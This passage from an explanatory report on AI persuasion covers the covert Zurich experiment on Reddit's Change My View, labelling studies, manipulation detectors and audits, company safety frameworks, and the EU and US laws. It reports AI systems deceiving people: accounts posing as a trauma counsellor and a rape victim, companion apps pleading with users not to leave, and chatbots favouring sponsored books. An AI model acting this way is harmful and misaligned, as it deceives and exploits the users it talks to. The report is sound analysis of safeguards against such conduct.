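|---|---|
| Generic: the models saw only the post | 16.8% |
| Personalised: they also had the poster's estimated age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Community aligned: a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
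| Human comments | 2.7% |

As in the paid experiments, personal information made little difference, and imitating successful messages didn't help. The large lead over human comments is less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned no posts to human writers and instead compared selected AI replies with whatever people happened to write. They also excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478 and may have raised the success rates. The Decoder reports a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is still well above the human figure.

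Change My View was a more realistic setting than a paid survey because other people were arguing there at the same time and nobody knew about the experiment. But everyone who posts on the forum has asked strangers to argue with them, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who haven't, and most persuaders don't have such a willing audience.

The AI accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful.

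Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. The model found a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, in 42.9% of them. References to outside sources, such as studies or laws, appeared in 74.8%, and disagreement or correction in 93.3%. Earlier studies found that most human replies on the forum make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare human and AI comments in the same discussions. They also didn't compare comments that earned a delta with those that failed, so their results don't show whether the false identities helped.

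The researchers reported that no user suggested during those four months that AI had written the comments. The forum found out because the researchers told its moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. Not seeing AI persuasion on social media is therefore weak evidence that there is none. It isn't evidence of a large hidden effect either, since an undetected operation may have no readers.

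The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team hadn't followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, according to Retraction Watch. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university also said the results would not appear in a journal. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed to a harm that counting deltas doesn't measure. People who come to the forum for an honest argument may no longer trust that they are talking to a person.

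## What can limit the harm?

With an honest label on the Zurich comments, readers of Change My View would have known that no trauma counsellor had written them. But a label only helps once the message reaches a reader, after a company has released a persuasive model and somebody has given it a goal. Tests before release and rules about use apply to those earlier steps, while most laws apply after the harm, by punishing whoever caused it.

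### Telling people that AI wrote it

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. GPT-4o wrote a message for each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

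The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label had reduced the effect by more than about a sixth, the study would probably have detected it. Almost everyone who saw the AI label (94.6%) believed it, so the result isn't due to people overlooking it.

Texts labelled as AI-written were slightly less persuasive than texts labelled as human-written, by 1.04 points, or 1.82 among people who believed the label they saw. Neither difference was statistically significant. As Gallegos and colleagues point out, a labelling law would leave human texts unlabelled, so the comparison between the AI label and no label matters more.

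The label's wording probably helped the AI's messages persuade people, because "expert AI model" sounds more flattering than the plain "AI-generated" that a law might require. The messages were also factual, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken personal stories more. This seems right, because a label on the supposed trauma counsellor's story would show that the story was false, while a statistic can still be true if an AI wrote it.

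Earlier results conflict, according to the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI, especially when compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another, participants disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds, so these ratings are a poorer guide to persuasion than the attitudes that Gallegos and colleagues measured.

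Labeling a chatbot as an AI might even make it more persuasive in conversation, since Tomaino and Jung found that people argue back less with an AI.

Disclosure may affect the sender's reputation more than the reader's opinion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact people. The campaign used either a person or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade. The table shows how much each change affected participants' judgements on seven-point scales.

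| Judgement | AI instead of a person (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
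| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

A campaign that admits to using a chatbot thus loses some goodwill, but apparently few conversations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to object especially strongly to an AI that tries to persuade. Instead, the objections to AI and to persuasion simply added up in the United States, and on four of the six measures in Britain their combined effect was smaller than the sum. All of these results come from people who only read about such a contact, for about 20 seconds on average.

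Campaigns can lose goodwill by using chatbots, which gives them a reason to avoid chatbots or hide their use. A disclosure rule therefore works only if someone can identify the campaigns that break it.

Disclosing a message's purpose may be more useful than disclosing its author, because people felt much more threatened by the persuasive aim than by the AI. But there is little evidence that such a warning protects anyone. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but this effect was statistically uncertain.

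### Warnings and audits

A browser or chatbot could also label persuasive strategies automatically and warn the reader about them. Like disclosure, this would act at a late step, but it wouldn't rely on the sender's honesty.

However, honest writers use the same strategies. Labruna and colleagues had language models look for six, including "justification", which means backing up a statement with an explanation or an appeal. A warning about justification would appear on nearly every good answer. Likewise, "5 days left" in Rosa's request is scarcity whether or not it is true, so the reader needs to check it against Kiva's clock.

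Suppose a detector that looks only for manipulation catches 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented and probably optimistic, since even the labels for ordinary strategies contain many errors. The share of the detector's warnings that are false depends on how common manipulation is. The table compares 10,000 ordinary conversations, assuming 1% are manipulative, with 10,000 goodbyes on companion apps, using the 37% rate of manipulation that De Freitas and colleagues found on five apps.

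| | Ordinary conversations | Goodbyes on companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 3,700 |
| Correct warnings | 90 | 3,330 |
| False warnings | 495 | 315 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 85% | 9% |

In ordinary conversations, more than five in six warnings would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% of honest conversations would help a lot, but about 35% of warnings would still be false.

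Audits can tolerate more errors because they need only the overall rate. If p is the true share of manipulative conversations, the detector flags a share m:

m = 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)

An auditor who knows the two error rates can solve this for p:

p = (m − 0.05) / 0.85

For the goodbyes, m is 0.3645, which correctly gives 0.37. For ordinary conversations, m is 0.0585, which gives 0.01, but that estimate is unreliable because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5.85% instead of 5% would flag just as many conversations even if none contained manipulation. Automatic audits are therefore most useful where manipulation is common, and the auditor has to measure the detector's error rates separately for each kind of chatbot, using a sample labelled by people.

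An auditor who compares many conversations can also notice patterns that no single reader can, such as the shopping chatbot's tendency to include caveats only for books that weren't sponsored. Another option is to check claims, which can be done before the reader sees them, though accuracy was only a limited safeguard in the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues.

### What companies test and forbid

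Google tests for manipulation before it releases a model. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "harmful manipulation" threshold in September 2025, and the current wording is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so cause extra harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

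Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations". It sets an alert level designed to be triggered before a model reaches the threshold, and assesses any model that triggers it more closely. If a model reaches the threshold, Google adds safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring and action against users' accounts. It then writes a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to agree before release.

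Whether a release is acceptable depends partly on competitors. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That conclusion can be correct for each company individually, but two companies could each cite the other's model to justify a release.

The tests use human participants, a company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring both efficacy (whether the model changes what people believe and do) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics). Both measures are necessary because, in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, using more tactics didn't reliably give the model more influence.

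Even a good measurement of efficacy isn't enough to tell whether a model has reached the threshold, because the threshold contains no number and harm on a severe scale depends on how many people the model reaches as well as on its effect on each of them. For some other dangers, Google has lower "tracked" levels that cover significant but not severe harm. It has none for manipulation, so it would probably have to use its other policies to deal with a companion app that pressures lonely users to stay.

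OpenAI went the other way. Its *Preparedness Framework* decides which dangers must be under control before a release, and until April 2025 persuasion was one of them. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company dropped the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria:

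- Plausible: there is a believable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the capability.
- Severe: the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm in this way with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing can be done to put it right.

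OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. That definition does seem to exclude most of what people fear from persuasion. A manipulated election, for example, has no obvious death toll or price. Persuasion might also fail the last criterion, because its effects usually fade and corrections can work. It clearly passes the second, since researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's criteria, but those were written for disasters such as biological attacks and leave out slow harm to many people.

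The old category probably gave little protection. OpenAI says the "low" and "medium" levels played no operational part in its work. It also released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor, while persuasion was still on the list.

Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its other policies. OpenAI has done some of both. It supports the C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and state laws on content provenance. Provenance records can expose a fake photograph, but the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests these records would do little against a persuasive text.

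OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other policies: limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. That prohibition is unchanged in the newer version that Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

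Models don't always follow their makers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against these rules, mainly using a model from the same company to judge the responses. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation.

OpenAI has shown no sign of bringing the persuasion category back. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the framework, but they concern monitoring, alignment and security. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention a persuasion test either, though it covers only the main points of the release.

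Anthropic relies mostly on usage rules and Claude's training. Its usage policy once banned all campaign and lobbying content. In September 2025, the company narrowed the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. This is close to the test of whether a feeling fits the facts. Claude may still raise money for Save the Children, as long as what it tells donors is true.

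None of these rules cover models that people can download and run themselves, such as the small Llama model that became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Someone who runs Llama on their own computer has no account for a company to close.

### What the law requires

The strictest law is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or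 social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban doesn't cover ordinary persuasion. The Act's preamble says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, don't in themselves count as manipulation. It also says that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm, which matters for a model that learned to deceive from its training reward.

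The last condition excludes a lot, including the invented repayment rate for bakers in Amina's town. That figure is deceptive and may well have changed the lender's decision, but a lender who puts in $25 can lose at most $25, which is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if the chatbot misled thousands of lenders, or one person who lent her savings.

It is also hard to prove that someone wouldn't otherwise have made a decision, and experiments can only measure effects on groups. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, compared with 26.8% after talking to the neutral one. If the persuasion put nobody off, it changed the decision of 34.4 people in every 100, or 56% of those who chose a sponsored book. A court could conclude that any one person who chose a sponsored book had more likely than not been swayed. Velez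 and colleagues found a one-point effect for hidden persuasion about basic income, which would be too small for a court to conclude this about anybody.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, applies at a much earlier stage. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers. Even without proof that there is a victim, the company has to evaluate the model before release, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI signed the code, so it has promised European regulators that it will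 assess a risk similar to the one it removed from its own framework.

The code lists persuasion as a means of manipulation and doesn't exempt honest persuasion. Most chatbots' everyday arguments fall outside the code because it covers only harm on a larger scale.

American state laws on companion chatbots are narrower. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule about suicide. It also requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one, and to regularly remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation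 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

A missing notice is enough to show that an operator broke these rules; nobody has to prove that the chatbot persuaded or manipulated anyone. But a companion can give the notice and then say "Please don't leave, I need you!" without breaking either rule. The reminders also come only every three hours, and most users say goodbye sooner than that. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part.

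Washington's House Bill 2225, from 2026, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including a chatbot simulating distress or loneliness when the user wants to leave. A rule like this is much easier to enforce than Article 5, because the evidence is in the chatbot's replies. A regulator could say goodbye to each app 200 times and count the manipulative replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did.
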